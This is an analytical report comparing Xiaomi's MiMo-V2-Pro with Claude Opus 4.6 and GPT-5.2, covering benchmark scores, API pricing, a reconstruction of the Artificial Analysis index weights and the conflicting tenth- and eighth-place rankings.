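# MiMo-V2-Pro against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2: benchmark rank and API price

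## The three models and who tested them

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released the large language model MiMo-V2-Pro on 18 March 2026. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, and ranked it tenth in the world, while Xiaomi said it ranked eighth on the same index. Xiaomi also described it as close to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on coding and on agent tasks. In agent tasks, a model works through many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. The technology site VentureBeat put the cost of MiMo-V2-Pro at about a sixth or a seventh of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged.

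### A week as Hunter Alpha

On 11 March, the model appeared as Hunter Alpha, free and with no stated developer, on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to dozens of AI models through a single interface. Developers used it for a week before they knew whose it was. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) lists its size as 1 trillion parameters and states that the provider logs all prompts and answers and may use them to improve the model.

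Many developers took Hunter Alpha for the work of DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose low-cost models had set off a fall in technology shares the year before. Chinese media expected DeepSeek's next model, V4, as early as April, and Hunter Alpha's size and capacity for long texts matched their reports about V4. When Reuters questioned the chatbot for a story carried by The Standard, its answers described it as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" but did not identify its developer. They gave its knowledge cutoff as May 2025, the same as that of DeepSeek's own chatbot. *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* (Jungco, 2026) reports expert opinions on both sides. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst said that a model's style of reasoning is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, thought the architecture did not quite fit DeepSeek's known models.

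Ozkul was right to doubt the guess. On 18 March Xiaomi's AI team, MiMo, identified Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro. The guess was still plausible, because the team's head, Luo Fuli, is a former DeepSeek researcher who worked on its R1 model.

Anonymous launches like this are fairly common because they bring in feedback from people who do not know whose model they are judging. The Chinese firm Zhipu AI had tested its GLM-5 on OpenRouter in February under the name Pony Alpha, and OpenRouter also lists disguised early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3.

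On its main launch page, Xiaomi reports that Hunter Alpha processed more than 1 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), that it led OpenRouter's daily chart for several days, and that the apps calling it most were coding tools. Xiaomi takes this usage as confirmation that the model is reliable in real development work. The evidence is weak, because coding tools process a lot of text and a free model that accepts very long inputs will attract them even if it is only fairly good. Xiaomi also cites testers who preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, in most scenarios, but adds that they tested an early version, which does not represent the final performance. The team kept changing the model for another week before release, so praise for Hunter Alpha applies to a different build. The listing also describes Hunter Alpha as accepting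 images, which the released model does not, so either the two builds differed in this respect or the listing was wrong.

### What Xiaomi released

A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. MiMo-V2-Pro has more than 1 trillion parameters, but only 42 billion, which vary by token, are active at a time. Using so few makes the model much cheaper to run than its total size suggests. Its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Flash, is about a third as large by either count, with 309 billion parameters and 15 billion active.

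MiMo-V2-Pro has a context window of 1 million tokens, which is the amount of text it can take in during a single interaction. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the work of relating each token to the others (attention) grows with the square of the input's length, so twice the text takes about four times the work. To reduce this work, Xiaomi uses hybrid attention, which mixes full attention with a form that needs less computation. For this model, the company raised the ratio of the lighter form to the full one from 5:1 to 7:1. Another component speeds up writing by predicting several tokens at once. Claude Opus 4.6 also offered a 1-million-token window, in a beta version, and both Anthropic and Xiaomi charged more for very long inputs.

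MiMo-V2-Pro reads and writes only text. Xiaomi has a separate model, MiMo-V2-Omni, for other media, whereas GPT-5.2 can also read charts and screenshots. Comparing scores on text doesn't help a buyer who needs a model to read charts and screenshots.

Xiaomi did not publish the model's weights (its parameters). When a developer does publish them, in an "open weights" release, anyone with enough hardware can download, run and inspect the model. Xiaomi had released MiMo-V2-Flash that way, under the permissive MIT license. Luo wrote on X that Xiaomi would open a variant of the new release "when the models are stable enough to deserve it", and in late April 2026 Xiaomi published the weights of the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Artificial Analysis still lists V2-Pro as proprietary in *MiMo-V2-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* classes V2-Pro's American rivals,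 Opus 4.6 and the OpenAI and Google models listed beside it, as closed too.

At launch, the model was available only through Xiaomi's own API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives the answer. Every outside test therefore ran on Xiaomi's servers. According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, the company began redirecting requests for V2-Pro to V2.5-Pro on 1 June 2026 and retired the old name on 30 June. Because Xiaomi has not published the weights and no longer serves the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the March measurements. Artificial Analysis has since moved its index to version 5.0, which shows no score for V2-Pro.

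Xiaomi's current model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, came out in September and scored 46 on a newer version of the index. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that this was the highest score of any open-weights model at the time. The drop from 49 therefore reflects a harder scale, not a weaker model.

### The rivals, and the one that went missing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The research organization Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 4.6 second among the 155 models it was tracking at the time.

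GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when MiMo-V2-Pro appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 thirteen days earlier, on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). It replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT the same day but left the older model available there for three more months. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat human professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, its test of professional work in 44 occupations, against 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

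Xiaomi's launch page includes GPT-5.2 in its score tables but leaves out GPT-5.4. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's previous model, so the scores don't show how close Xiaomi had come to the best model OpenAI sold. The choice was not improper, since GPT-5.4 had come out only thirteen days earlier, which left little time to rerun the benchmarks, and OpenAI still sold GPT-5.2 to developers. The comparison with Opus 4.6 doesn't have this problem, because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship at the time. It later became a legacy model, still available in November (Dubach, 2026).

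### Settings, tokens and caches

All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before answering. The reasoning effort setting controls how much they write. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced a fifth and highest level, "xhigh". Opus 4.6 has four levels (low, medium, high and max), and within each level, adaptive thinking lets the model vary how much it reasons from one problem to the next. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems but adds time and expense on easy ones, and Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort to medium if the model is overthinking a task.

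One model can therefore produce quite different scores and quite different bills. Artificial Analysis deals with this by treating each pairing of a model and a setting as a separate entry, or configuration. These are the ones it set beside MiMo-V2-Pro:

| Model | Developer | Released | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | xhigh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | adaptive reasoning, max effort |
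| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | xhigh |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | 18 March 2026 | reasoning, no level given |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ran at their top settings. Opus 4.6 defaults to "high", one step below its top setting, so a developer who keeps the default is using a different configuration from the one tested, and probably a cheaper one.

Developers pay for these models by the token, with one price for input (the text the model reads) and a higher one for output (the text it writes). Reasoning counts as output and can make up most of it. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on MiMo-V2-Pro, the model wrote 77 million output tokens, about 70 million of them reasoning. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use than one with a higher price if it writes more. OpenAI argued this for GPT-5.2, which cost more per token than GPT-5.1 but less for a given quality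 of result on several of the company's agent tests.

Caching lowers the price of repeated input. An agent usually sends the whole history of its task to the model at every step, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. The provider can store that text in processed form and charge less for it the next time. For GPT-5.2, the discount is 90%. Anthropic also charges for putting text into the cache, a fee that Xiaomi waived at launch.

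### Whose numbers

Xiaomi published two launch pages with slightly different claims about MiMo-V2-Pro. On the main page, Xiaomi rates the model's coding above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its general agent performance near Opus 4.6. On the other, Xiaomi makes a more modest comparison, placing the model in the same tier as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (Google's November 2025 model) for coding, agent work and tool use. Xiaomi also gives the price there as one-fifth of Anthropic's, not a sixth or a seventh.

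Both pages state that MiMo-V2-Pro approaches Opus 4.6 in coding, but neither supports this with a score. The claim is based on the experience of engineers at Xiaomi, which sells the model. The claim about agent tasks is better supported because Xiaomi gives benchmark results for it, with Opus 4.6 ahead.

The outside measurements come from Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests itself. Its article *MiMo-V2-Pro*, dated 20 March 2026, reports the score of 49, the tenth place and the cost of running the index. The article compares MiMo-V2-Pro with GPT-5.4 on one agent test, but with GPT-5.2 on cost.

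Press reports mixed the two. VentureBeat's article, the fullest of them, gave MiMo-V2-Pro's rank as tenth in one passage and eighth in another without noting the difference. It also credited a result on GDPval-AA, an agent test of office work, to "Xiaomi's internal data" and then wrote that Artificial Analysis had verified Xiaomi's claims. But GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's own test, and the article's figures exactly match those Artificial Analysis published. Readers would think that Xiaomi had measured the result and Artificial Analysis had confirmed it, when there had been only one measurement.

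## What a score of 49 measures

MiMo-V2-Pro's 49 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests, so it doesn't mean that the model got half the questions wrong. The tests make up version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. For that version, the company replaced three tests that the best models had nearly mastered with three harder ones. VentureBeat reported in January that top scores had fallen from 73 to about 50. A 49 from March 2026 is therefore a much stronger result than a 49 from late 2025.

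### Ten tests in four categories

The index has four categories, each worth 25%: agents, coding, general, and scientific reasoning. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a web page that combines several indices, lists the tests in each category.

The agents category has two tests. GDPval-AA tests office work by having the model produce documents, slides or spreadsheets. A judge model compares the result with another model's work, and many comparisons yield an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model acts as a phone company's support agent and guides a simulated customer through a repair. It passes if, for example, the customer's mobile data works at the end.

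Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode measure coding ability. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 difficult command-line tasks, such as modernizing a COBOL program or recovering a password, and automatic tests check whether the model succeeded. In SciCode, the model writes Python code that solves a scientific problem one step at a time.

The general category consists of three benchmarks. AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents. IFBench tests whether the model follows exact instructions, and a program can check compliance by fixed rules. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and whether the model declines to answer when it can't recall the fact.

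Three tests cover scientific reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and CritPt has unpublished physics research problems written by more than 50 working physicists.

The table gives each test's weight in the whole index and the three models' results. All values are percentages except the Elo ratings and the index totals. Values marked ≈ come from calculations explained below.

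| Test | Weight | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 16.7% | 1426 | 1606 | 1462 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3% | 95.0 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7% | 40.9 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| SciCode | 8.3% | 42.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| AA-LCR | 6.25% | 60.7 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| IFBench | 6.25% | 68.8 | 53.1 | 75.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6.25% | ≈27 | ≈46 | – |
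| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 6.25% | 30 | ≈60 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 28.3 | 36.7 | 35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25% | 87.0 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| CritPt | 6.25% | ≈1 | 13 | 11.5 |
| **Intelligence Index** | | **49.2** | **53.0** | **51.3** |

Artificial Analysis made these measurements, and other sites republish several of them. MiMo-V2-Pro's results come from Dataconomy's *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), updated on 26 March, and match the copy in Design for Online's *Xiaomi* (2026) except for one missing decimal point. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026) lists most of the Opus 4.6 results but omits the decimal point in two of them. LLMBase's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives the test results for GPT-5.2, and Design for Online's *OpenAI* gives the total. The Elo ratings for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*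 as it stood on 18 March.

### The weights inside a category

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% for each category of version 4.0 but not the weight of each test. Coding is the easiest category to check, because Artificial Analysis also publishes it as a separate score. If Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice as much as SciCode, MiMo-V2-Pro's coding score is

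(2 × 40.9 + 42.5) / 3 = 41.4

which is the published figure. Equal weights would give 41.7. The 2-to-1 split also reproduces the published coding scores of Opus 4.6 (48.1) and GPT-5.2 (48.7), as well as the 34.7 that Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* lists for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. Four matches to the first decimal leave little doubt. Terminal-Bench Hard therefore makes up a sixth of the whole index and SciCode a twelfth.

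The best guide to the scientific reasoning weights in version 4.0 is the set that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 in June. Version 4.1 counts Humanity's Last Exam twice as much as GPQA Diamond or CritPt, and it keeps the 2-to-1 split in coding. The same proportions in version 4.0 would give Humanity's Last Exam 12.5% and the other two tests 6.25% each. In the general category, VentureBeat reported 6.25% for each of the two AA-Omniscience measures, which leaves 12.5% for AA-LCR and IFBench, probably split equally. The weights in the agents category can only be worked out from the totals, after the AA-Omniscience results have been calculated.

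### Correct, wrong and unanswered

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that Artificial Analysis gives the model no search tool and tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

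The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, while declining to answer costs nothing. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Artificial Analysis gives MiMo-V2-Pro +5 and Opus 4.6 +14. In other words, out of every 100 questions, MiMo-V2-Pro answered five more correctly than incorrectly.

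The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including partially correct and unattempted ones. A rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of the model's answers were false. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the rate as a share of all answers, but it gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

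With the definition settled, MiMo-V2-Pro's accuracy follows from the two published numbers. Call the share of correct answers *a*. The share of wrong answers is 30% of the rest, or 0.30 × (1 − *a*), and the difference between the two shares has to be 0.05:

*a* − 0.30 × (1 − *a*) = 0.05, so *a* = 0.35 / 1.30 ≈ 0.27

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) puts the model's hallucination rate two percentage points above that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for which VentureBeat reported 58%. A hallucination rate of 60% and a score of +14 give an accuracy of about 46%.

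Out of 100 questions, MiMo-V2-Pro gets about 27 right and 22 wrong, and leaves 51 unanswered or only partly answered. Opus 4.6 gets about 46 right and 32 wrong, and leaves 22 unanswered or partly answered. MiMo-V2-Pro makes fewer errors mainly because it attempts fewer questions. Excluding partial answers, it is right on about 55% of the questions it answers, compared with 59% for Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis attributes MiMo-V2-Pro's positive score mainly to its low hallucination rate, compared with 48% for MiMo-V2-Flash. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little stored knowledge but few hallucinations may suit work with tools, because a model that detects a gap in its stored knowledge can look the fact up. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2-Pro for that sort of work. But the 27% matters more to someone who asks it factual questions without a search tool.

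The Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the absence of hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) as two separate parts of equal weight, rather than using the combined Omniscience Index (+5 for MiMo-V2-Pro, +14 for Opus 4.6). MiMo-V2-Pro scores 27 for accuracy and 70 for absence of hallucination, a sum of 97. Opus 4.6 scores 46 and 40, a sum of 86. AA-Omniscience therefore adds more to MiMo-V2-Pro's Intelligence Index than to Opus 4.6's, even though Opus 4.6 has the clearly better Omniscience Index.

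### Rebuilding the total

One conversion remains before the parts can be added up, since an Elo rating is not a percentage. *WorkGenesis* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives Artificial Analysis's formula for a later version of GDPval-AA: subtract 500 from the rating and divide by 2,000. Applied to version 4.0, it turns MiMo-V2-Pro's 1426 into 46.3%. If GDPval-AA counts twice as much as τ²-Bench Telecom, the agents category comes to

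(2 × 46.3 + 95) / 3 = 62.5

The general category, with four equal parts, comes to 56.6. Scientific reasoning comes to 35.9 before anything is added for CritPt. The total is then

(62.5 + 41.4 + 56.6 + 35.9) / 4 = 49.1

The published figure is 49.2. Each percentage point on CritPt adds a sixteenth of a point to the index, so the missing tenth of a point corresponds to a CritPt score of about 1%. Rounding in the other results could shift that estimate by a few points, but not enough to bring it near the 13% that Opus 4.6 scored.

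The same method gives 53.0 for Opus 4.6, which matches the published total. Weighting the two agent tests equally would give about 51 for MiMo-V2-Pro and nearly 55 for Opus 4.6, and neither matches the published score. Artificial Analysis therefore very probably used these weights and this Elo formula.

The rebuilt totals also show where the gap of almost four points between Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2-Pro comes from. Opus 4.6 gains about 1.5 index points on GDPval-AA, 1.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.9 on Terminal-Bench Hard, 0.8 on SciCode, 0.7 on CritPt, 0.6 on AA-LCR and 0.2 on GPQA Diamond, for a total of nearly six. MiMo-V2-Pro gains about 1.0 on IFBench, 0.7 on AA-Omniscience and 0.2 on τ²-Bench Telecom, which reduces the gap by about two points.

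IFBench is MiMo-V2-Pro's clearest win over Opus 4.6, at 68.8% against 53.1%, partly because Opus 4.6 scored five percentage points lower than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 beats both with 75.4%. MiMo-V2-Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 on τ²-Bench Telecom is less certain. Dataconomy also lists a 99.3% result, presumably from a different setup, that would put Opus 4.6 ahead, but only the model's 92.1% result fits the index total.

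MiMo-V2-Pro beats GPT-5.2 by ten percentage points on τ²-Bench Telecom and is close on GDPval-AA. It trails on both coding tests, all three science tests, and the tests of long documents and instructions. Those nine results alone would put GPT-5.2 about four points ahead on the index, but its actual lead is two. AA-Omniscience must account for the difference, because MiMo-V2-Pro gives fewer wrong answers when it lacks the right one. GPT-5.2's index total implies that its scores for accuracy and absence of hallucination on that test add up to only about 65, compared with 97 for MiMo-V2-Pro.

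The three models score between 87% and 90.3% on GPQA Diamond, a spread that accounts for only about 0.2 index points. Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt better indicate how the models handle hard scientific questions, and MiMo-V2-Pro is well behind on both.

### Which gaps are real

Artificial Analysis placed MiMo-V2-Pro among these models in March 2026:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index 4.0 |
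|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 51 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 50 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 47 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 41 |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its score varies between runs. Artificial Analysis ran certain models more than ten times and, according to VentureBeat, estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index. If ±1% means one index point, the interval extends less than one point either side of the score, and about 95 out of 100 such intervals would contain the model's average score over many runs.

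If each model's score is uncertain by ±1 and the errors are independent, the gap between two models is uncertain by about ±1.4 (the square root of 1² + 1²). The one-point gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and GLM-5 falls within that range, so the index doesn't show which of the two is better. Opus 4.6's lead of 3.8 points is well outside it, as is MiMo-V2-Pro's eight-point improvement on MiMo-V2-Flash. The gaps to GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, each about two points, are probably real too, but they exceed the uncertainty by less.

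Scores can also change without any change in the model. The Decoder reported a score of 50 for GPT-5.2 when version 4.0 launched in January, and the later figure is 51.3. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA and revised the Elo ratings that feed the index. A one-point difference between scores from different months may come from such revisions.

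More seriously, the stated interval covers only how the score might vary if the same model took the same tests again, not how it might change with different tasks of the same kind. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times. The published percentages correspond to 54 successes in 132 attempts for MiMo-V2-Pro, 61 for Opus 4.6 and 62 for GPT-5.2. Xiaomi's model is therefore only seven or eight successes behind its rivals on a test that makes up a sixth of the index. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on this test with its thinking mode off, at 49% against 46%, although it scored higher on most other tests with thinking on.

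If we treat the 44 tasks as a random sample of all such tasks, a score of 41% is uncertain by up to about ±15 percentage points, which alone would move the index by about ±2.4. The gap between two models is less uncertain than either score, because both models attempt the same tasks and a hard set lowers both scores. Still, ±1 understates the uncertainty about how the models would compare on a buyer's own work.

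The model's reasoning setting can matter more than any of this. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 scores 33.6 on the same index, almost 18 points below its result at xhigh and far below MiMo-V2-Pro. A developer who turns reasoning off to save time or money should not expect the performance that earned GPT-5.2 a 51 at xhigh.

### Unlike skills in one number

Version 4.0 is a text-only test suite in English. Artificial Analysis measures image input, speech and other languages separately, so MiMo-V2-Pro's score doesn't reflect its lack of image input or its ability in Chinese. Speed and price don't affect the score either.

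An average is useful only if the tests measure roughly the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this using Artificial Analysis data from July 2026 on 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve of the study's tests. The tests were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two tests always rank the models in the same order. The main statistical analysis found a single common factor behind the scores, which supports using one number to separate strong models from weak ones.

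Zhu then left out one test at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four tests closest to paid work, predictions from three underlying factors were modestly better than predictions from one, but the single factor did better with another family of prediction methods. A single score therefore probably loses some information about what a model is good at, and the loss is likely to matter most when models are close. Much of the correlation across the 96 configurations comes from the gap between weak and strong ones, whereas MiMo-V2-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are within four points of one another.

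MiMo-V2-Pro's results vary enough between categories that the choice of weights affects how far it trails Opus 4.6. It beats Opus 4.6 by about four points in the general category, 56.6 to 52.5, but trails by about seven in coding and eight in scientific reasoning. An index of only those last two categories would put Opus 4.6 more than seven points ahead instead of four. In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index and replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with a different customer-service test. MiMo-V2-Pro had outscored Opus 4.6 on both dropped tests. Its only other lead in the ten tests was on the hallucination half of AA-Omniscience, whose weight fell from 6.25% to 4%.

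## Why the rank was given as tenth and as eighth

On both of its launch pages, Xiaomi cites Artificial Analysis as the source for the eighth place and adds that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked second among Chinese models. Two days later, Artificial Analysis described a list in which the model was tenth, just behind GPT-5.2 Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI tuned for programming, and just ahead of xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta.

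VentureBeat attributed the tenth place to Artificial Analysis but the eighth only to "established intelligence indices", so a reader could easily think the ranks came from two different indices. Xiaomi's figure was still in use on 15 July 2026, when the Chinese portal Sina carried a text that placed MiMo-V2-Pro eighth in the world and second in China on the Artificial Analysis ranking. By then Xiaomi had retired the model, and Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index.

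### The leaderboard in mid-March

Neither company's text names all the models ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro, but scores from the surrounding weeks, all on version 4.0 of the index, are enough to identify most of them.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | ≈57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 51.7 |
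| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 51.3 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (xhigh) | OpenAI | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 49 in January |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | OpenAI | – |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | Xiaomi | **49.2** |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | xAI | 48 |

Gemini's score of 57 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same. The Sonnet 4.6 figure comes from Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, from April. GLM-5 already had a score of 50 on 13 February, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026).

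Seven of these models were clearly ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro in March. Tenth place means nine models were ahead, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex are the likely candidates for the other two. Opus 4.5 had 49 points in January, which could be slightly above or below 49.2. GPT-5.3 Codex has no score in the table, but it succeeded GPT-5.2 Codex, which was already ahead.

The reconstruction also assumes that each model counts once, at its best setting. GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 could probably have scored above 49 at a lower setting too. If Artificial Analysis had counted those settings as separate entries, MiMo-V2-Pro would have ranked lower than tenth.

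### Which counts give eighth

For MiMo-V2-Pro to rank eighth, two of the nine models have to drop out. Several ways of counting would do that, and some other plausible ones would not:

| Way of counting | Models ahead | Place of MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 9 | 10th |
| Without the two Codex models | 7 | 8th |
| Equal rounded scores share a place | 7 | 8th |
| The list as it stood on 18 February | 6 or 7 | 7th or 8th |
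| Without models that a newer version had replaced | 6 | 7th |
| Only the best model from each developer | 4 | 5th |

The two days between Xiaomi's launch and the Artificial Analysis article can't explain the difference, because all nine models, including GPT-5.4, were already out. Xiaomi would have had to use a much older list. When Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) appeared on 18 February, Sonnet 4.6 had just taken second place behind Opus 4.6, so neither Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview nor GPT-5.4 could have been on the list yet. A score of 49 would have ranked eighth that day, or seventh if GPT-5.3 Codex was also missing. But that list was a month old at launch, and it would be odd for a company to rank a new model against it. Xiaomi's main launch page also has an index chart that includes MiMo-V2-Pro, which suggests a more recent list.

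A simpler explanation is that Xiaomi left out the two Codex models, which would put MiMo-V2-Pro eighth. The Codex models are specialized versions of OpenAI's general models, and Xiaomi presents the index as a measure of "comprehensive intelligence", so it may have wanted to compare only general-purpose models. The benchmark tables on its main launch page don't include a Codex model.

Ties could also explain the eighth place, though this is less certain. GPT-5.2 Codex and MiMo-V2-Pro both round to 49. If Opus 4.5 still rounded to 49 in March, only seven models had a higher rounded score, and all three would share eighth place. But Artificial Analysis revised some scores after January, and if Opus 4.5 had risen to 50, MiMo-V2-Pro would be ninth. A preliminary score about half a point higher could also have put MiMo-V2-Pro ahead of the other two.

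Excluding older models does not explain the rank of eighth. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Codex and Opus 4.5 all had successors by March, and removing all three would put MiMo-V2-Pro seventh. Xiaomi also seems unlikely to have considered GPT-5.2 too old to count, since it compared MiMo-V2-Pro with that model in its own benchmark tables.

Xiaomi also did not rank developers by their best model. That ranking would have put it fifth, behind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu AI, which is arguably the more interesting result for a phone maker.

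The omission of the Codex models is therefore the most likely explanation, but this is an inference, because Xiaomi doesn't explain its count and Artificial Analysis doesn't comment on the difference.

### Second in China, for a week

Xiaomi's other claim, that MiMo-V2-Pro ranks second among Chinese models, is correct under either count. GLM-5 is the only Chinese model among the nine models ranked above MiMo-V2-Pro. The next Chinese models below it, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 47 and 45.

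MiMo-V2-Pro did not hold its rank for long. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had released M2.7 on 18 March, the same day as MiMo-V2-Pro, but Artificial Analysis apparently had not scored it by 20 March. The article of that date gives MiMo-V2-Pro the highest GDPval-AA Elo of any Chinese model, 1426, although M2.7 later received 1494. On 25 March, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) reported an index score of 50 for M2.7 and placed it ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro, which left Xiaomi third in China. If nothing else had changed, MiMo-V2-Pro was also eleventh in the world and no longer offered the "top-10 global intelligence" that VentureBeat had recommended to companies.

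The change means less than it seems to. Design for Online's *MiniMax* lists M2.7's unrounded score as 49.6, 0.4 points above MiMo-V2-Pro. The uncertainty on the gap between two models is about ±1.4 points, so the index can't show which is better. GLM-5 was also within that range, so China's top three models were practically level in late March.

The same uncertainty applies to the world ranking. GLM-5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex and Grok 4.20 Beta all scored within about a point of MiMo-V2-Pro. With all the errors in its favor, it could have placed seventh, and with all of them against it, eleventh. Tenth and eighth are both in that range, so even a correct count could have given either rank on a different run of the tests.

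The leads higher up the list are more secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 were about eight points ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro, about the same as its lead over its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Flash. Ranks don't show the size of these gaps. In this list, the gap between ninth and tenth was a fraction of a point, while the gap between second and third could be as much as four points.

New releases then pushed the model down the ranking. By 30 April, GPT-5.5 had 60 points, Claude Opus 4.7 had 57, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52. Counting M2.7, six new models were above 49, so six weeks after its release MiMo-V2-Pro could have ranked no higher than sixteenth.

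### One successor, three scores

MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the successor that Xiaomi released in April, scored 54 on version 4.0 of the index, 42 on version 4.1 and 26 on version 4.3. The model had not become worse. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, and the Artificial Analysis version history shows how often:

| Version | In use in 2026 | Main changes | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
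| 4.0 | January to June | Ten tests in four equal categories | 54 | – |
| 4.1 | June to August | Three agent tests replaced by harder ones, IFBench removed | 42 | – |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | New grader model for three tests, updated customer-service test | – | – |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA Diamond removed | – | – |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA added | 26 | – |
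| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September to October | New judge models, new way of fitting Elo ratings | – | 46 |
| 5.0 | October to November | Three tests added, four removed, physics test replaced | – | – |
| 5.0.1 | since November | Physics test regraded | – | 30 |

The June revision made the agent tests longer and gave them more weight. In Terminal-Bench Hard, a model could take at most 100 steps and read at most 1 million tokens per attempt. Its replacement, Terminal-Bench 2.1, allows 250 steps and has no token limit. Artificial Analysis also raised the GDPval-AA limit from 100 to 250 steps and replaced the phone-support test with one set in banking. The agents category rose from 25% to 34% of the index.

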